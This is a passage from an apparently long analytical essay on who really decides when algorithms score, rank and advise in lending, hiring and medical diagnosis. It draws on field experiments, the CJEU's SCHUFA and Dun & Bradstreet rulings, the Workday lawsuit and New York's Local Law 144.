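Finally, the principal in these papers either designs the AI or has one that shares its aims. Most hospitals and counties instead buy their systems from a supplier, which has commercial interests and knows more than they do about how the software weighs one kind of error against another. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a buyer that cannot inspect this weighting will tend to approve it unchanged. The supplier then has real authority over decisions that its staff and contract never mention.

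## Scores and cut-offs in lending

Banks that buy credit scores from an agency are often in this position, though few were fifty years ago. When the United States passed its fair-lending laws, borrowers applied in person, and a loan officer decided whether to approve the loan and at what price. Many people saw the officers' discretion as a likely source of discrimination, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). In online lending, machine learning models now do most of the underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms.

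When a lender removes the loan officer, judgment remains at other points in the process. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. A customer officer collects the applicant's accounts and personal details. A model adds more than 20,000 variables from the central bank's credit register, data vendors and consumption records, and then recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A randomly assigned loan officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

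| Step | Question | Who settles it at this company |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What counts as a bad loan? | The company: any payment more than ten days late is a default |
| Data | Which facts count? | The model's designers and the customer officer |
| Score | How risky is this applicant? | The model |
| Cut-off | How much risk is acceptable? | The company's loan policy, under a regulator's 24 per cent cap on interest |
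| Departure | Who may approve a refused applicant or change the terms? | The loan officer, who must write down her reasons |
| Review | Was the decision right? | The company, which may not keep records of refused applicants |

The loan officer has the last word on every file, but other people have answered most of these questions before she opens it.

### What the score predicts

Each lender has to define default. The Chinese company counts a borrower who pays two weeks late as a defaulter, although it usually gets at least the principal back. Under this definition, a borrower who always repays, but late, is a bad risk even if the company loses almost nothing on him.

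The clearest evidence that the choice of target matters comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was for people with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. So the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

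A test of accuracy would not have revealed this, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and his co-authors then trained models to predict different targets, using the same data and the same cut-off. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

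A lender must similarly choose whether to predict late payment, lost principal or profit. Lawmakers can also partly decide which data lenders may use. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, for example, lenders may not use social networks as a source of information about a borrower's ability to repay.

### Where the line falls

Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender *g*, a default loses *l*, and the applicant's chance of default is *p*. On average, lending brings in (1 − *p*)*g* and costs *pl*. It pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which is the case when

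*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If *g* is 100, the cut-off is 10 per cent when *l* is 900 and 20 per cent when *l* is 400. The table shows 100 applicants who each have a 15 per cent chance of default.

| | Default loses 900 | Default loses 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned from the 85 who repay | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Lost on the 15 who default | 13,500 | 6,000 |
| Result of lending to all 100 | −5,000 | +2,500 |
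| Cut-off | 10% | 20% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The model's prediction is the same in both columns, so whoever set the loss at 900 or 400 decided these cases before anyone saw a file. In the first column, 85 of the 100 people refused would have repaid.

Neither number is fixed. The loss, *l*, depends on how a lender collects its debts. At the Chinese company, collectors visit defaulters, may contact their relatives and business partners to shame them into paying, and finally sue. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company generally recovers at least the principal. Harsher collection lowers *l*, so the lender can accept riskier borrowers.

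The gain, *g*, depends on the interest rate. Suppose a lender with no cost of funds makes a one-year loan of 1,000 and would lose 600 if the borrower defaulted. At 24 per cent interest, *g* is 240 and the cut-off is about 29 per cent. At 36 per cent interest, the cut-off would be 37.5 per cent if the higher rate did not cause more defaults. A cap on interest therefore limits how much risk a lender will take. The company had let its model decide alone since 2021. It brought loan officers back in 2023, partly because of the 24 per cent cap, according to Chen and colleagues.

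The formula counts only the lender's own gains and losses. If the lender also counted the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid, and valued it at 125, the cut-off would rise to 225/(225 + 900), or 20 per cent. Cutting the loss from 900 to 400 would raise it by the same amount. A lender has little reason to count this harm unless asked, because its accounts show defaults but not wrongful refusals, and it rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

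More than one organisation may set a cut-off for the same loan application. American mortgage lenders receive recommendations from government underwriting systems. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) note in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that lenders often apply tougher standards than these systems do, so a lender can reject an applicant whom the software recommended for approval.

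### Officers against the machine

In the largest experiment, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared human underwriters with an automated system that replaced them at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. The lender randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to a human or to the system, and about 140,000 loans resulted. The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The system's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher and a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower.

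Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required an exception and a higher rate when a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value. Underwriters compete with other lenders for a dealer's business, and a risky loan just under 125 per cent let them offer a good price without asking anyone. They approved weaker borrowers there, at lower rates. These loans followed the rule but were the kind it was meant to discourage. After three years, the machine's loans just below the cut-off had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

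The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on complex ones. This goes against the common idea that a bank should automate easy cases and give hard ones to people. But "complex" here means that default was hard to predict from the file, as with a borrower who has a poor credit record and large debts. An underwriter who knows nothing beyond the file has no advantage in such a case.

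### Officers who can adjust the score

Experts are more useful when they have information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that in effect lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All used a platform that scored customers from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line for each. Many had little room to depart from its recommendations, because their own approval procedures required the platform's report. Some had to follow the recommended line strictly, and others needed a senior manager's permission to exceed it.

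From the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers had a slider to raise or lower the credit line. Moving it also changed the report, so an adjusted line still satisfied the paperwork. These suppliers departed further from the model than before, by 18 per cent more than the control group. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests that their knowledge was mainly about customers the model had underrated.

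The share of credit that customers failed to pay on time then fell by 13 per cent more in the group with the slider. Almost all of the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private companies with such accounts.

Suppliers with the slider took on more late payment from customers that several suppliers were competing for, although their total orders grew far more than the control group's. The order figures cover each supplier as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from the same customers. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were pursuing sales as well as safety, while the platform's model was built only to predict payment. By that standard the adjustments were errors, but they may have been sensible for the supplier's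 profits. In the abstract of the 2020 version, Costello and colleagues report only that the effects were stronger in competitive markets. The experiment followed outcomes for just two months, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 bank-like loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers set the interest rate and the term as well as the amount. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the model, but the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of loans.

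The average gain is weaker evidence for the officers than it looks. Chen and colleagues couldn't observe what would have happened on the model's terms, so they assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default. The officers' loans were on average 27 per cent larger than those the model recommended. Since the assumption rules out larger loans making default more likely, lending more to people who mostly repay is bound to look profitable. For applicants the model would have refused, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the average rate.

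Comparing loans shows more about when an officer's judgment helps. The table lists how much more or less the officer's decision added per 100 yuan lent when a loan had a given feature.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in value added (yuan per 100 lent) |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family might help repay | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flows | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.22 |
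| Approved close to a public holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |

The gains came from conversations, and the losses from favouritism, pressure, tiredness and attempts to redo the model's work. Chen and colleagues interpret requests for documents as distrust of the algorithm. That interpretation is less certain than the number itself, because an officer might also request documents out of concern about the applicant.

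Pay also mattered. The company had put up a large screen showing officers each other's approvals in real time. From July 2024, its evaluations gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of her past loans. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and hometown ties did less damage, but the losses linked to distrust of the model and to fatigue grew. Officers held responsible for defaults apparently relied more on their own judgment, even when the model was better.

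Better explanations may help officers choose when to disagree. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which officers and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either did alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already accurate and the gain came from a small number of corrections. Officers who could see which factors had driven the recommendation did not override it much more often, but they chose their cases better, especially when the factors seemed to contradict one another. This reduced wrongful refusals without a significant rise in bad loans. Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report another experiment, at an Asian microloan company, in which officers did much better when they had both plenty of information and the machine's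 explanations.

A score can also make officers work harder, whereas Athey and colleagues described the danger of "falling asleep at the wheel". In a randomised trial by Paravisini and Schoar at a bank for small businesses, credit committees that received scores put in more effort, made more profitable loans and passed fewer cases up to managers. One explanation is that superiors can check the committee's work against the score. The committees also still had to reach a decision themselves.

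### Discretion and discrimination

These profit figures don't measure whether officers treat applicants equally. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* found that in American mortgage data from 2009 to 2015, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable non-minority applicants. Algorithmic lenders showed no such gap in rejections, but they still charged minority borrowers more. The paper estimates that discrimination by loan officers denied loans to between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants.

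In the final version of the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues (2025), bias by officers could explain much less of the difference in refusals. Risk factors such as credit scores and debts explained most of it. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of that. Even the race-blind underwriting systems approved minority applicants less often, because these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. An officer who always follows such a system will therefore also approve them less often.

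Human review does not reliably correct a biased model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender that sends only uncertain predictions to a human reviewer. The reviewer can use her knowledge to approve an applicant whom the model wrongly marked as risky because it was trained on few people like him. But she can also refuse applicants the model would have approved, and if she does this more often to members of a protected group, they end up worse off than with no review.

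### When the score is already the decision

A German case raised the question of whether the lender or the scoring agency makes the decision. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, based on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to erase data about her, according to *SCHUFA case* by the law firm TLT. European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm came from the independent choice of whoever used the score.

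In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency's production of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had told the CJEU that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on that description. The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the agency could give.

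In the terms used earlier, the bank had formal authority, but the CJEU looked at who had real authority. The result is odd for the agency, because its legal position depends on what its customers do. The same score can be a decision if one bank treats it as final, but only evidence if another weighs it against an interview. As MediaLaws explains in *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the bank's refusal to lend to OQ and, if so, whether an exception applied.

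It is hard to establish whether loan officers are using their own judgment or just following a score. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may be following the score blindly, or they may be examining each file and finding that the score is usually right. Checking the files in which the other evidence favoured approval can help distinguish the two. If the officers refused those applicants as well, they were following the score.

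A second case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned what an applicant may learn. A mobile phone company in Austria refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides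 what the applicant may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains in its guidance for companies.

From such an explanation, a refused borrower might learn that two missed payments raised her estimated chance of default from 8 to 15 per cent. She could then check the payments and dispute them. She would not necessarily learn why the lender set the cut-off at 10 per cent, because the right concerns the use of her data, and the lender's estimates of *g* and *l* are not data about her.

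The consumer credit directive of 2023 goes further for loans. Under national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, when a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision. A reviewer with the same file and the same 10 per cent cut-off will again refuse an applicant scored at 15 per cent. To reach a different answer, the reviewer needs either new facts about the applicant or permission to lend above the cut-off.

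## Shortlists and rankings in hiring

A lender can approve every applicant who clears its cut-off, but an employer with one vacancy can hire only one, so a job applicant's rank matters more than their score. Most large employers leave at least part of the ranking to software. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94 per cent used automated tools to filter or rank candidates.

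Hiring software usually works in stages. An applicant tracking system, the database that stores the applications, first removes those that don't meet a requirement in the advertisement, such as holding a licence. If the employer wrote the requirement, this is execution. The software then scores the remaining applications, and here it begins to take over judgment, because somebody has to decide what the score should measure.

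Some tools rank applicants by how similar their résumés are to the job description. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the tool measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ranked résumés this way with three language models and looked at who came in the top tenth. Other tools learn from past hiring. Li and colleagues trained one to estimate the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, also lists a talent-search system whose builders measured its success in clicks and conversions. Neither similarity nor the predicted chance of an offer directly measures how well an applicant would do the job. Copying the wording of the advertisement can raise her similarity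 score, and resembling people the firm has hired before can raise her predicted chance of an offer.

Finally, the software sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads from the top. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, reading 1,000 applications takes almost nine hours, so few employers read them all. A small firm that has never bought a screening tool may still see a ranking, because job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter also use machine learning to recommend applicants.

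### Two thirds of the narrowing

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. The software picks 10, and a manager interviews them and hires one. The software has narrowed the field a hundredfold and the manager tenfold. Narrowing can be measured in bits, where one bit is a halving of the field.

| Stage | Applicants before | Applicants after | Narrowing | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes the shortlist | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times | 6.6 |
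| Manager chooses | 10 | 1 | 10 times | 3.3 |

The software therefore does two thirds of the narrowing, although the manager chooses the new employee and signs the contract. She would have to interview about 32 people to do half of the narrowing herself.

Bits measure how much selecting the software and the manager each did, not how well they did it. A program that drew 10 names at random would also account for 6.6 bits. But the order of the two stages affects quality, because the manager can find out at the interview that a shortlisted candidate is unsuitable, but she never sees the application of an excellent candidate the software rejected.

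Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants would be outstanding, and the software shortlists four of them. The manager hires one of the four and is pleased with the software, although it rejected the other 16. She could check by reading a random 50 of the 990 rejected applications, but there is a 43 per cent chance that the sample would include none of the 16. If the software had shortlisted none of the 20, she could not have made an outstanding hire, however well she judged people.

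### Looking for people the model does not know

A firm rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have done, just as a lender rarely finds out whether refused borrowers would have repaid. A model that learns from interviews therefore gets no evidence about applicants who weren't interviewed. If the model underrates a group at the start, the firm may never interview enough people from that group to reveal the error.

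Li and colleagues tested a remedy on data from a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared a standard model, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, with an exploring model, which also gives credit for uncertainty. Suppose both models give two applicants a 20 per cent chance. The data include thousands of people like the first applicant, so her true chance is almost certainly between 18 and 22 per cent. They include few people like the second, whose true chance could be between 5 and 35 per cent. The standard model ranks the two equally. The exploring model ranks them by the top of the range, so it selects the second applicant for an interview and learns from the result.

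| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but they differed sharply in whom they found. A manager who receives 10 names cannot tell which model produced them. Whoever decided how much weight to put on uncertainty has largely determined how many Black and Hispanic applicants she will meet, perhaps without thinking of the decision that way.

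These figures are estimates from past applications, because the company never let either model choose. For applicants who were not interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar people who were. This would mislead if recruiters had noticed something about the applicants that was missing from the data, but it seems they had not. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those who passed strict screeners did no better at interview than those who passed lenient ones. A harder problem is that the measure of success, being hired, depends on the company's own judgment. If its interviewers judge poorly, the model learns to find people who impress them. Somewhat reassuringly, for a small group of employees with performance ratings, the models' scores matched later ratings and promotions better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

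### Managers who see every applicant

An employer could avoid hidden rejections by showing managers all the applicants, with a score beside each name. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The work resembled data entry or answering calls, and the median employee stayed 99 days. The test, an online questionnaire, rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings and could ignore them.

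People hired with the test's help stayed about 25 per cent longer than people hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22 per cent of the overrides they could have made.

When a manager's override rate was one standard deviation above average, her hires left sooner, staying about 6 per cent less time. If managers had overridden the test only when they had useful information it lacked, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Sometimes a manager passed over a green or yellow applicant for a red one and then hired the better-rated applicant in a later month. Those greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the reds hired before them, and the yellows 12 per cent longer. The overrides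 did not bring in faster workers either, at least in the six firms that recorded output per hour.

The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues could see hires but not job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned her down would therefore look as if she had overridden the test. But the result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened. It may not carry over to skilled jobs, in which an interview can reveal more. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Still, managers at these firms who were free to hire applicants the test had rated lower tended to choose the wrong ones.

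### Better software and recruiters' attention

Athey and colleagues predicted a different problem, in which recruiters make less effort and follow the software too readily. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's actual maths score. He gave each recruiter one of three AI tools or none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was.

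| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the stronger AI did worse than those with the weaker one. When decisions were scored as right or wrong, the gap was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5). He also scored decisions from 1 to 10 according to how confident the recruiter was. On that scale, the weaker AI's users led by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

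The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while the weaker AI made recruiters spend 50% longer, perhaps because they felt they had to check it. This doesn't quite fit the idea that recruiters stopped paying attention.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The stronger AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time if the recruiters had accepted its advice, so their interventions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Even the recruiters with a perfect tool lowered accuracy by 15 points by overriding it. Collins also notes that one of the two imperfect tools was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have caused part of the difference in behaviour.

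Collins is right about this task because the recruiters, like an underwriter who sees only the loan file, had almost no information that the software lacked. The experiment cannot show how useful overrides would be from recruiters who had met the candidates.

### Following a biased recommendation

People who accept good advice more often also accept its flaws. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 online participants, who were not professional recruiters, to choose candidates to interview for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each time, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two résumés belonged to white men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth to an unqualified candidate. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often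 white candidates were in the majority. The table gives their estimates for high-status jobs.

| What the AI recommended | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
| White candidates somewhat more often | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates somewhat more often | 26% | 25% |
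| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The AI was simulated, but the 74 per cent figure came from real language models ranking résumés. When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference. In some conditions, participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted their choices substantially towards them, for example when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for a high-status job.

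The study's design made it easy to follow the AI. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so any hint could break the tie. Participants also could not choose two from each group, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. People would probably have resisted the AI more if the candidates had clearly differed in quality. But ties are common at a shortlist's cutoff. Among 1,000 applicants, the tenth and eleventh may be almost equally good, and the software puts one on the list and leaves the other off.

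A recruiter who sees only one shortlist is also unlikely to spot the bias, because a list of white men may be a coincidence. The pattern shows only when somebody combines the results of hundreds of lists, and even the combined results can hide it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service with seven selection stages. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, the overall results looked equal, but the audit found disparities at particular salary levels and ages, and for people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

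### Interviews without an interviewer

Software can also interview shortlisted applicants and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and had received 70,884 applications. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed a first screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

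The AI's interviews led to job offers for 9.73 per cent of applicants, compared with 8.70 per cent for interviews by humans. The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hires were no less productive. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI.

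Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the AI covered more of the required topics and did so more consistently, whereas what a recruiter learned from a human interview depended partly on who conducted it. But about 5 per cent of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 per cent had technical trouble. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

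Real authority moved less here than with a shortlist. The AI removed nobody from the list except applicants who hung up or lost the connection, and recruiters could read everything it had learned. But the AI interviews did change how recruiters decided. They gave AI-led interviews higher marks than their own, mostly by giving medium scores in place of low ones, but relied less on those marks and more on the language test. The higher marks could mean that the AI drew better answers out of applicants, or that recruiters mark more generously when they only read an interview. The figures on job starts and retention support the first explanation. The experiment covers one company and one type of job, and Jabarian has since taken an unpaid advisory post there.

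### When the vendor helps to reject

It is not obvious whom job applicants can sue if screening software rejects them unlawfully. In 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

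American discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs. Mobley's lawyers therefore argued that it had become the employers' agent, the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. Employers have always had staff who reject unsuitable applicants and pass on the rest. If employers hand that task to a vendor's software, the lawyers argued, the vendor also takes on the duty not to discriminate. Workday replied that it only supplies a tool, and that its customers set the criteria and make the decisions.

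In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the agent theory. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. By this reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet program that a recruiter uses to sort applicants is not an agent. Her distinction is close to the one between judgment and execution. She also saw nothing in the law that treats delegating to a program differently from delegating to a person. In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his claim of age discrimination.

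In the latest dispute, Workday, which has its headquarters in California, argued that the state's employment law did not apply. The judge answered that this would perversely expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She let the California claims proceed in June 2026, Morgan (2026) reports in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*.

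None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Mobley still has to prove that it did, and the effect of Workday's ranking may be difficult to separate from the effect of the settings each customer chose. If he wins on the agent theory, a vendor can no longer avoid liability just by leaving the final choice to its customer.

### New York's test of discretion

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the results are public, as *BiasLab* (2026) summarises. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool shortlists 7 of 600 men and 3 of 400 women, their selection rates are 1.17 and 0.75 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.64. The law sets no minimum for this ratio and relies on publicity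 instead.

Whether an employer needs an audit at all depends on how much discretion its staff keep. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules, which it began to enforce in July 2023, narrow this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The output counts for more than any other criterion.
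- The output overrules a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, and experience and education 30 per cent each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33 for the score, 34 for experience and 33 for education, it no longer needs one, although the shortlist may hardly change. Official weights are also a poor guide to how much people rely on the tool. Participants in the Washington experiment were free to ignore the AI but mostly did what it recommended.

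A ranking is even harder to classify. If the software rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants on their scores alone, the rule plainly applies. But if it only sorts them and a recruiter reads from the top until she has 10 good candidates, the employer can argue that she used her own discretion throughout, even though the applicant in 600th place gets the same result either way.

Each employer assesses for itself whether its recruiters keep enough discretion to exempt it from the law, and it does not have to publish that assessment. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the legally required notices from 13. The others may have broken the law, used no such tool, or concluded that they were exempt. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they don't know how many employers failed to comply. The public learns little when a duty depends on something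 that only the employer can observe. The number of applications that no person opened would be easier to check, since a tracking system can log it. For example, if the log showed that recruiters opened 40 applications out of 1,000, the ranking determined the outcome of the other 960.

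## Advice to doctors who keep the final say

Doctors can usually compare an AI's conclusion with their own because they examine the patient themselves, whereas a recruiter can't do this for an application she never opens. The value of doctors' final say depends on how they decide when the two conclusions differ.

Suppose that a doctor working alone gets the diagnosis right for 75 of 100 patients, and an AI gets it right for 85. Both are right for 65 patients and both are wrong for 5. Of the other 30, the AI is right for 20 and the doctor for 10. If she always follows the AI, she gets 85 right. If she could tell which of them was right each time, she would get 95. If she tossed a coin over every disagreement, she would get 80, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI.

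The doctor can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) on the 10 patients whom only she diagnosed correctly, or by ignoring right advice (under-reliance) on the 20 whom only the AI diagnosed correctly. To beat the AI, she must settle more than two-thirds of these 30 disagreements correctly.

### When two are better than the better one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

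The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One study in the pool used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

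Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But in the lending experiments, officers chose their overrides better when they could see the reasons for a recommendation. The pooled results varied widely, so explanations may well help in some settings and not in others.

Doctors who keep the final say on diagnosis are increasingly keeping a task that AI does better, at least in written tests. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with it scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74, according to *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*. GPT-4 alone reached a median of 92 per cent, according to the medical reference service epocrates. It also reports that o3, a later OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, ranked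 the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Internal medicine physicians scored 15.9 per cent on a subset of them. In written cases, somebody has already examined the patient and noted what matters, so these tests make AI look better than it would in practice.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how doctors combine their own judgment with an AI's. (Nikhil Agarwal of MIT is not the Agrawal who wrote about prediction and judgment.) The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of an abnormality and said whether they recommended follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether a radiologist also saw the patient's clinical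 history, the predictions of an AI model called CheXpert, both or neither. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

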